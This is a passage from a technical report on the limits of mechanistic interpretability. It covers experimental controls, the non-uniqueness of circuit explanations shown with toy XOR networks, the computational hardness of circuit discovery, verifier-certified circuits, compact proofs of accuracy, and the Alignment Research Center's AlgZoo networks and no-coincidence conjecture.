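A study that reports understandable structure should run its whole procedure on a random network and report how the results differ from those on the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends narrower comparisons, such as randomising one block of a trained network to check whether a result depends on what that block learned, or testing partly trained versions to see when the structure appears.

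Causal interventions need controls too. Researchers often compare the effects of removing a supposedly meaningful direction and removing a random one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used a stricter control by shuffling the labels on the examples and calculating a new direction in the same way. In a Llama model, the direction from shuffled labels had 61–76% of the effect of the original. The original direction would have passed a comparison with random directions, even though most of its effect wasn't specific to the concept it supposedly represented.

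Researchers should also train each SAE more than once, because only 30% of the features reappeared with different starting weights in Paulo and Belrose's comparison. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which used a different matching rule and other models, found that fewer than 4% did. But the features' overall statistics, such as how they responded when researchers removed weights from the model, were stable. An estimate of how many features people can understand may therefore be more reliable than a claim about any one feature.

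A study that reports failing to interpret a network needs a positive control, a case where the structure is known to exist. Researchers could compile a known program into a transformer or plant known features in artificial activations, then check that their method finds them. If it doesn't, its failure on a trained network is weak evidence about whether people could understand that network.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) recommends positive controls together with independent tests of what an explanation implies. One such test was the prediction that a weight-sparse model would fail on long nested lists, which concerned the whole network's behaviour rather than the examples the explanation was based on. Even if an explanation passes all of these checks, other explanations might pass them too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem.

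## Whether a behaviour has one circuit, and whether it can be found

More than one explanation of a behaviour can pass every control in the previous section. Identifiability is the question of whether any amount of evidence could rule out all but one of them. If we can observe only the sum of two numbers, for example, we can't work out what they are from any amount of data.

Researchers usually try to explain a behaviour in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Gao's team did for quotation marks in Python code. Others start with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and search for where the network carries it out, much as Jenner's team searched for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero.

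In 2025, researchers tried both approaches on small networks they had trained on logic functions. The networks were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Neither approach gave a single answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

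### Counting circuits by hand

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network that is small enough to search on paper. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network has six units:

v₁ = x₂  v₂ = x₁  v₃ = x₁  v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂  v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂  v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The output is the XOR of all six units, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Units v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so they cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅. The last unit is always 0. The output therefore always equals x₂.

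A circuit here is any subset of the six units, with the rest set to 0. There are 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and 16 of them give the right output for all four possible inputs. Leaving out v₆, which never makes a difference, there are eight:

- v₁ alone
- v₁ with v₂ and v₃
- v₁ with v₄ and v₅
- v₁ with all four of the others
- four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅

The pairs work because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Adding v₆ to each of the eight gives the other eight.

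These circuits suggest different algorithms. The circuit with only v₁ copies the second input. The circuit with v₂ and v₄ checks whether the inputs differ and then uses the first input to work out the second. Both give the correct output for every input, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them.

The smallest circuit, v₁, reproduces the behaviour but leaves out units on which the full network's output depends, so preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. If a researcher changes v₂ from 0 to 1 in the full network, the number of units equal to 1 goes up by one and the output flips. Someone who believed that v₁ was the whole explanation would have predicted no change.

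A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. Here is a network that computes XOR itself:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  output = h₁ − 2h₂

For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The neuron h₁ is active when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is active when both are. One description of the network is that it outputs 1 when h₁ is active and h₂ is not. Another is that it outputs 1 when exactly one of the two neurons is active. Both descriptions are correct for every input, because h₂ is never active without h₁.

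A causal intervention can distinguish between these interpretations. With both inputs at 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. If a researcher sets h₁ to 0, only h₂ remains active, so "exactly one is active" predicts an output of 1, while "h₁ but not h₂" predicts 0. The actual output is 0 − 2 = −2, which matches the second prediction if we count anything below 0.5 as 0. Some ambiguity therefore comes from testing a network only in states that ordinary inputs produce.

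### When a mapping is too flexible

Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a general definition. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. To test this, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the equivalent swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

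The algorithm's values may not correspond to single neurons, so researchers first need a way to find them. They transform a layer's activations h into a new set of coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and transform the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

A training procedure adjusts the function φ, called the alignment map, until the swaps match as often as possible. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations and similar linear maps, which could undo the random rotation that Bau's team applied to an image classifier. In doing so, they assume that networks store information along straight directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that assumption, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

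Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction becomes meaningless if φ can be any reversible function. In that case, a perfect mapping exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
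- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's values.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable, though they note that some networks don't meet them. They also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

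The proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so a flexible enough φ can convert each pattern into the value the algorithm would compute for that input. After the swap, the reverse map can supply activations that make the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

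They also tested whether ordinary training could find such mappings. In one task, a network receives four short lists of numbers and must answer yes if the first two lists match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Two proposed algorithms fitted the early layers of a trained network well with linear maps, but fitted the third layer much worse. With a flexible map, they fitted all three layers almost perfectly. A researcher using linear maps might have concluded that the network had finished comparing the lists before the third layer, but one using flexible maps would have found no sign of this. The most flexible map was more than 80% accurate even in a network with random weights.

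The second experiment used a version of the task that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied in Mamba. The model reads a sentence such as "Ana and Ben went to the park. Ben gave the ball to" and should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task. The flexible map reached 100% on models of every size with random weights, another false positive of the kind described in the previous section.

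These experiments show that a high score is not enough, but the flexible maps sometimes failed. A third algorithm for the list-matching task, which begins by copying the first list, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map wasn't powerful enough, since the information seemed to be present. Accuracy was also low when they trained the map for the language task on one set of names and tested it on another, apparently because the map had learned about particular names rather than the order in which names appear.

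The "dilemma" is that researchers have no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be. A linear map may miss something the network represents in a more complicated way, while a flexible one may find anything. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never resolved the same argument about probes.

### Choosing between explanations

One response is to use stricter criteria. The failure on new names suggests that researchers should test a mapping on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. This would rule out many lookup tables, because they have no entries for new inputs. But it wouldn't rule out all of them. In most of the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the flexible maps worked on new test examples, and the team doesn't know why.

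Another response is to prefer simpler explanations. In the largest Pythia model, a flexible map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. As the model learned, the best possible score didn't change, but simpler maps could reach it. A plot of accuracy against flexibility would show this change, which a single score would hide. Sutter and colleagues say their results may incline people towards linear maps, but that they can't justify this intuition formally. They recommend linear maps when there is good reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

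Explanations can be judged by standards other than simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a framework based on explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. But different virtues can favour different explanations. In the six-unit network, the circuit with only v₁ is the simplest, while an account of all six units correctly predicts the effects of more interventions.

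A third response is to accept several explanations for different purposes. Someone who wants a smaller network that gives the same answers can use v₁ and delete the rest. Someone who wants to know what happens if a unit fails needs all six. Having several explanations is harmless if they give the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters, but it is a serious problem if their predictions match in every case a researcher has tested and differ in a new situation.

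If a behaviour has five correct explanations that a person could follow, the network is still interpretable in at least one useful sense. These results are therefore more of a problem for claims that a particular circuit is how the network works than for interpretability in general. It is unclear how far the results apply to large models. A logic function with two inputs has only four cases, so many mechanisms can fit them. A more complex task would rule out more alternatives, but a larger network also has more room for redundant parts.

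### The cost of searching

Even if a behaviour has a small and understandable circuit, researchers have to find it. A network with 30 units has 2³⁰ subsets of units, or about 1.07 billion. At a thousand tests a second, checking them all would take about 12 days. Each extra unit doubles the time, so 40 units would take about 35 years and 60 units would take more than 36 million years.

A clever method might avoid checking every subset, so these figures don't prove that the search is infeasible. A pack of 52 cards has far more orders than a 60-unit network has subsets, yet anyone can sort one in a few minutes. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the time grows with the square of the number of units, doubling the network quadruples the time. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would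 also give efficient methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this theory to questions about inputs, such as which parts of an input explain a network's decision, and compared neural networks with simpler models. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, applied it to circuits. They studied networks made of layers of ReLU neurons and asked whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, either on one given input (the local version) or on every possible input (the global version). They proved both versions are NP-hard.

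One of their proofs uses a well-known NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether a group of people contains k people who all know one another. The proof turns the group into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The weights are chosen so that the network has a sufficient circuit of size

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

if and only if k such people exist. For k = 4, this is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. The formula works because six pairs can involve as few as four people only if all four know one another. An efficient way to find small circuits in any network would therefore also be an efficient way to solve the problem about acquaintances.

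Adolfi and colleagues proved that no search method can confine the explosive growth in running time to the size of the circuit, unless another widely believed conjecture is false. Such a method would be slow only when the circuit is large. If it took 2ᵏ × n² steps, where k is the size of the circuit and n the size of the network, finding a circuit of 10 neurons in a network of 10,000 would take about 100 billion steps, which a modern computer can manage. Limiting the number of inputs and outputs or the size of the weights doesn't avoid the explosive growth either.

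Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. No efficient method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, such as at most 10 neurons larger, and efficient methods can't always get as close as researchers like in percentage terms, even with more time for closer matches. The team also ruled out three kinds of method that rely on probability, including one that gives the right answer in all but a small number of cases. These results depend on standard conjectures too. But the proof about percentages does not rule out a cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size, which might be good enough for someone trying to understand a network.

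### Other questions about circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions a researcher might ask. The table lists the main ones, with the answers for the six-unit network from earlier.

| Kind of circuit | Question | Answer in the six-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Which units reproduce the behaviour by themselves? | v₁, among others |
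| Necessary | Which units belong to every circuit for the behaviour? | None |
| Ablation | Which units break the behaviour if removed from the whole network? | Any one of v₁ to v₅ |
| Robustness | How many units can fail, whichever they are, before the behaviour breaks? | None |
| Patched | Which units change the output when given other activations? | Any one of the six |
| "Gnostic" neurons | Which units respond to a given concept, such as "the inputs differ"? | v₄ and v₅ |

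Researchers need to be clear about which question they are asking, because the answers can differ. In this network, no unit is in every circuit, yet removing any one of the first five breaks the behaviour. A team looking for units that every circuit contains could conclude that v₂ doesn't matter, while a team removing units one at a time could conclude that it does.

Many of these questions turned out to be NP-hard, and some belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Checking a local circuit takes only one run on the given input, but a global circuit must work for every input. A network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 1.07 billion possible combinations of them, so checking even one proposed global circuit may take an enormous search. For many kinds of sufficient circuit, finding one is hard even in networks with few layers.

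Adolfi and colleagues also identified less demanding problems that researchers can solve efficiently, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This kind of circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit whose removal would stop it from doing so, but its other units may not be needed.

A researcher can find a quasi-minimal circuit in a 30-unit network by putting the units in any order and testing the first 15. If they fail to reproduce the behaviour, the researcher tests the first 22. If those succeed, the researcher tries numbers in between. The first 18 might fail, and then the first 20 and the first 19 might both succeed. Since the first 18 units fail and the first 19 succeed, the first 19 are a quasi-minimal circuit, and unit 19 is the breaking point. This takes five tests instead of a billion, and a network with a million units would need only about 20.

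The result is much less informative than the smallest circuit. The researcher learns that unit 19 matters in combination with the 18 before it, but some of those 18 might do nothing. A different order could lead to a different circuit with a different breaking point. Still, knowing one unit that will break a circuit is useful for some purposes. Adolfi and colleagues used the same idea for circuits that change a network's output through patching.

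### Are trained networks worst cases?

NP-hardness means that no efficient method works for every network, including those built specifically to encode a hard problem. Training doesn't build networks that way, so the circuits in trained networks may be much easier to find. Engineers routinely solve large examples of some NP-hard problems, because practical examples have structure that a good program can exploit.

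Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst-case approach by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to say which simplifying assumptions are safe. They also argue that experience fits the theory, since current search methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave like the network. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both problems can arise even when the search is easy. If a behaviour has many correct circuits, we should expect different methods to find different ones. A method can also find an unfaithful circuit because it uses a bad measure of faithfulness.

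Evidence from trained networks is more encouraging, though limited. Gao's team found small circuits in weight-sparse models, and Nainani's team found compact ones in a protein model. Neither team had to find the smallest possible circuit, the requirement that makes the theoretical problem so hard, but their searches also did not rule out a better circuit.

Weight-sparse training suggests that researchers could avoid the problem by training networks whose circuits are easy to find. This fits the advice in the 2024 paper to look for methods that exploit extra knowledge about a network's structure or work only on restricted architectures. The hardness results therefore count strongly against a universal tool that would find the smallest circuit in any network, but they are much weaker evidence that people can't find useful circuits in the networks they actually train.

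### Circuits with a guarantee

Most methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs, which doesn't guarantee that the circuit matches the network on other inputs. For example, the small network from the first section outputs ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). When a = 3.5 and b = 3, the circuit containing only the first neuron gives 0.5, the same as the network. But when a = 2.5 and b = 4, the network gives 1.5 and the circuit gives 0.

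Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that provably match the network across a whole range of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output, to check that

the difference between the two outputs ≤ δ

for every input in the range, where δ is a tolerance they choose in advance. In the example above, with a and b each allowed to vary by 1, the verifier would reject the circuit for any δ below 1.5. Around a = 7 and b = 3 it would accept the circuit even with δ = 0, because a stays larger than b throughout.

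The team's main method for finding a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one unit at a time, keeping a removal only if it passes the verifier's check. They compared this with the same procedure using sampled inputs. The networks were image models commonly used to test verifiers. In the handwritten-digit network, a unit was a neuron, and in the others it was a convolutional filter, which detects one pattern across the image.

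| Images | Average units, sampled | Average units, certified | Sampled circuits that hold across the range | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
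| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All of the certified circuits hold across the range by construction. They needed only one to three more units on average, but finding them took thousands of times as much computing time. The figures for sampled circuits are low, but the standard is demanding. A circuit fails if its output differs too much from the network's at even one point in the range, and that point might be an image no camera would ever produce. This standard is right for someone worried about deliberate attacks, but it may be stricter than necessary for someone who wants to know how the network usually works.

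The team also certified circuits against changes in the units outside them. Researchers usually set those units to zero or to their average activation, and the choice can affect whether a circuit appears to work. The verifier instead checked every combination of activations that those units could have over a range of inputs. Of the circuits that researchers would have accepted with zeros or averages, 33% to 63% passed this check, depending on the images and the method. Certified circuits for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes each to find and kept an average of 66 filters.

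Removing units one at a time doesn't always lead to the smallest circuit. In the six-unit network, v₁, v₂ and v₃ together form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is a correct circuit on its own. This happens because adding a unit to a working circuit can break it, as adding v₂ to v₁ does. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this can't happen when the verifier checks the inputs and the outside units together. Removing units one at a time then leads to a circuit from which no group of units can be removed without breaking it, although a smaller circuit might still exist elsewhere in the network.

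To look for the smallest circuit, the team used blocking sets, which are sets of units whose removal breaks every circuit. Any working circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set. Suppose the blocking sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4}. A circuit must then contain unit 4 and either unit 2 or both 1 and 3, so it needs at least two units. If the verifier confirms that units 2 and 4 form a working circuit, it is a smallest circuit, and the team doesn't have to check the other subsets.

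Choosing the fewest units that cover all the blocking sets is itself NP-hard, but existing programs often solve it quickly. The team considered only blocking sets of up to three units, which was sometimes enough to confirm that a circuit was as small as possible. So finding a smallest circuit can be feasible in a trained network despite the worst-case results, at least when the network is small.

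A guarantee of this kind doesn't make a circuit unique. If two units are exact copies and the behaviour needs only one of them, a circuit with either copy can pass the verifier, and the order of removal determines which one the researcher finds. Even with the certificate, someone still has to work out what the remaining neurons or filters represent. As Hadad and colleagues acknowledge, current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so the method's reach depends on how quickly verifiers improve.

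## How short a complete explanation can be

A verifier can guarantee that a circuit matches a network, but this is little help to a person if the circuit is almost as big as the network. People understand a network in a strong sense only if they can derive its behaviour from a description much shorter than a list of its inputs and outputs. Even a system that works perfectly may have no such description that a person could use.

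### Moves with no reason except that they work

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that chess was a hard test gave the example of an endgame database, which lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmates, so the moves are provably the best. People can describe some of them in familiar terms, such as exposing the king. But another move may shift the king one square for no reason except that this wins, perhaps because of where one piece will stand 20 moves later. The commenter concluded that such moves contain nothing to interpret and can become more alien as the database grows.

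The list soon becomes too long to read. Two kings and a rook can stand on the board in at most 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, and each further piece multiplies the number by about 60. The database could also be described in a few pages, by giving the rules of chess and the instruction to work backwards from checkmate. But this description doesn't help a person see why a particular move wins, since they would have to repeat an enormous calculation to find out. An explanation therefore has to be short and require little work to derive the behaviour from it.

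A neural network has too few weights to store an answer for every chess position, so it must rely on regularities to play well in positions it hasn't seen. It could still combine some regularities that people can understand with a great many exceptions that they can't.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much work an explanation saves. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

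The team then looked for proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure b. Running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but is useless.

Each of the proofs in between combines a program that calculates b from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the program's answer is never higher than the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

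To find shorter proofs, the team first worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. For the list 50, 48, 30, 7, the head gives about 92% of its attention to the 50. Lists with several numbers just below the largest are the hardest. For 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53%.

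This explanation reduces the number of lists that need checking. The head's output is a weighted average of what each number contributes, so a list with several different numbers behaves like a blend of simpler lists. Roughly, if the network is right about simpler lists such as (7, 50, 7, 30) and (12, 50, 12, 30), it must be right about (7, 50, 12, 30). So the team only had to check lists made of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The number of cases scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the saving grows quickly with longer lists. Checking every list of ten numbers would mean running the network 64¹⁰ times, or about a billion billion.

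Even shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for how those parts combine. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the explanation's assumptions.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.07 billion |
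| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Treat parts separately, with a correction | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Treat parts separately, without the correction | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

Checking only the simpler lists instead of every list cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The next step cuts the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The choice of proof doesn't change the networks' actual accuracy. The guarantee is lower because the proof can't rule out errors that the networks don't actually make.

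The correction shows how understanding a network can improve a proof without lengthening it. Suppose the network adds two quantities, f and g, that both depend on the same number y. When y is 1, f is 0 and g is within 1 of 10. When y is 2, f is 10 and g is within 1 of 0. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums of f and g gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which combines the value of f when y is 1 with a value of g when y is 2. A better method moves the average of g for each y into f. Then f is always 10 and g varies only between −1 and 1, so the minimum is 10 − 1 = 9. This works because g depends mostly on y, which the team could learn by studying the network.

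More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some proofs relied on the claim that a number's share of attention depends only on its size. In networks where this claim was closer to true, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy, although the relationship accounted for at most 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations found by any other method, because a guarantee depends on both the accuracy and the simplicity of the explanation.

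The main obstacle was noise, the small errors with no apparent pattern that each approximation leaves. If 100 parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1 at random, the total is usually around 10 in size, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof must allow for 100 unless someone can show why the errors partly cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table of weights in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that such errors often cancel for no short, understandable reason.

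"Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a short and largely correct explanation, but it leaves out irregularities that take up much of a proof. The team found no short account of how the network does the copying, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks. The team suggested that future researchers might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

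### Explaining a network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center, which funded that work, is trying to develop such estimates. It published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The largest network the Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its researchers put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but could not fully explain it.

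The Center's unusual standard is that an explanation must provide an estimate of the network's accuracy derived by reasoning from its weights, not by running it on examples. If a network chooses between ten options, an estimate of 10% would technically qualify, but it would be very poor. The Center judges estimates in two ways.

One way to judge an explanation is to compare it with sampling. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should let us estimate the accuracy at least as closely with the same amount of computing. The Center conjectures that a method that does this always exists, given suitable advice about the network, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle could provide a formal definition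 of mechanistic interpretability.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures unexplained coincidences in bits. A fact with a 1 in 2 chance of being true by accident carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries 10. Researchers add up the surprise from the coincidences their explanation relies on and from those it leaves unexplained. They fully understand the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. That number can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

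The simplest worked example has 10 weights and two neurons. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and reports the position of the smaller one. With ideal weights, its neurons would end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), just like the two-neuron network at the start of this report, and whichever is above zero identifies the smaller number. The trained weights come very close. In some cases, the network's decision depends on whether

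a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

is positive or negative, where a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. This can matter only when the two inputs are nearly equal. For example, if a₀ is 1 and a₁ is 0.9995, the network gets 1 and 1.0003 the wrong way round.

The researchers used the size of this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The explanation used 14 bits of surprise for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 bits for two near-equalities like the one above. The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly about the number needed to find the network by training.

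The network with 32 weights finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries between the weights to reduce the number of cases. Their estimates roughly match those from sampling, but the Center is less sure that they amount to full understanding.

The 432-weight network has 16 neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers found that some neurons track the largest number so far, while others track the largest number with one item left out. The second-largest number is the smallest of the maximums obtained by leaving out each item in turn. For the list 3, 9, 5, these maximums are 9, 5 and 9, so the answer is 5. The researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand on this principle, and it was 99% accurate.

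But the explanation covers only five of the trained network's 16 neurons well. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in their own version. The errors in their approximations also grew as they moved on to more complicated neurons. The Center says matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

By ordinary standards, researchers know quite a lot about the 432-weight network. They have a plausible algorithm and can point to neurons that carry out part of it. They have not yet explained its actual accuracy, including why it gets roughly 5% of lists wrong. This is much harder than explaining how a network could do the task, but it is closer to what someone would need to predict rare failures. Language models can easily perform the same tasks as the networks in AlgZoo, so the Center argues that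 anyone who hopes to understand language models completely should first be able to understand these networks.

### Must there be an explanation?

The Center keeps looking because it believes a network can't perform so well for no reason. Its argument starts from a principle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed: any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up 10% of the digits of π, though nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 made up 11%, they would expect there to be a reason.

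The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits, meaning arrangements of logic gates rather than parts of a neural network. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the outputs behaved like random numbers, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 matches. The chance of no matches would be roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have no matches, for reasons that are easy to see. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros at the end into ten ones.

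According to the conjecture, a single efficient program can check for reasons of this kind when given a hint about each circuit. Every circuit with the property would have a reasonably short hint that makes the program accept it, while for 99% of random circuits, no hint would make the program accept. If the figure were 100%, each hint would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. With 99%, the hint only has to make the property plausible, so the conjecture is much weaker.

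The Center chose this property after rejecting simpler ones. It first considered circuits that always output 1, but a program could check this fairly well by trying a few inputs, without needing an explanation. Many random circuits also give the same output for every input, so the property wouldn't be much of a coincidence.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. The Center thinks it may be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. The LessWrong version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes that the Center formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while, though the Center's confidence in its research programme partly depends on the conjecture.

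Other researchers have since built on the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. If one of those stronger versions is false, then the assumption or the original conjecture must also be false.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest using neural networks instead of circuits. The calculation above assumed independent outputs, so they looked for random networks whose outputs are nearly independent. They prove that very wide networks have this property when their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because it averages about 0.4, but subtracting that average fixes the problem.

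Gowers's principle is compatible with the endgame database. If one of 20 legal moves wins, it isn't an outrageous coincidence that it is one particular move, so the move may need no further reason. But if a network without access to the database finds the winning move in thousands of new positions, something about the network must account for this.

Even if an explanation exists, it may be too long or too strange for people to follow. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that a program can use for safety checks, such as estimating the risk of a very rare failure, because it doesn't think it is safe to assume that people will understand the relevant parts of a network. It expects that the length of the hints need only grow slightly faster than the size of the circuit, but for a network with billions of weights, that would still be far too long for a person to read. The conjecture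 could therefore be true even if people can't interpret large networks. If it is false, the Center says it may lose faith that networks can be explained even in a form that only programs can use, and change direction.

### Could people follow the explanation?

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism adds a requirement that the Center leaves out, that people can understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the principle using two sets of concepts, those the machine uses and those people understand. Some of the machine's concepts may be unfamiliar but learnable, such as the AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters learned from puzzles. Others, which they call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms, however good the teacher.

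In the strong version of the principle, people can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, and in the weak version, most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within some class of "explanatory complexity", which nobody has yet defined. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with enough time and memory, and perhaps people can likewise understand any mind of the same explanatory class with enough time, notes and good tools.

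Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a precondition of mechanistic interpretability because it is unclear how researchers could make progress if most of a network's important concepts were alien. They say that a convincing argument against even the weak version should make researchers consider working on something else. Their argument shows why the field needs the principle but, as they acknowledge, it isn't evidence that the principle is true. They leave a precise statement and a proof to future work.

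The precondition also seems too strict for many purposes. A researcher who wants to detect one dangerous behaviour needs to understand only the concepts involved in it, so the research could succeed even if 90% of the network were alien, as long as the behaviour depended on the other 10%. Even if the weak version is true, people could still miss the part of the network responsible for a serious failure.

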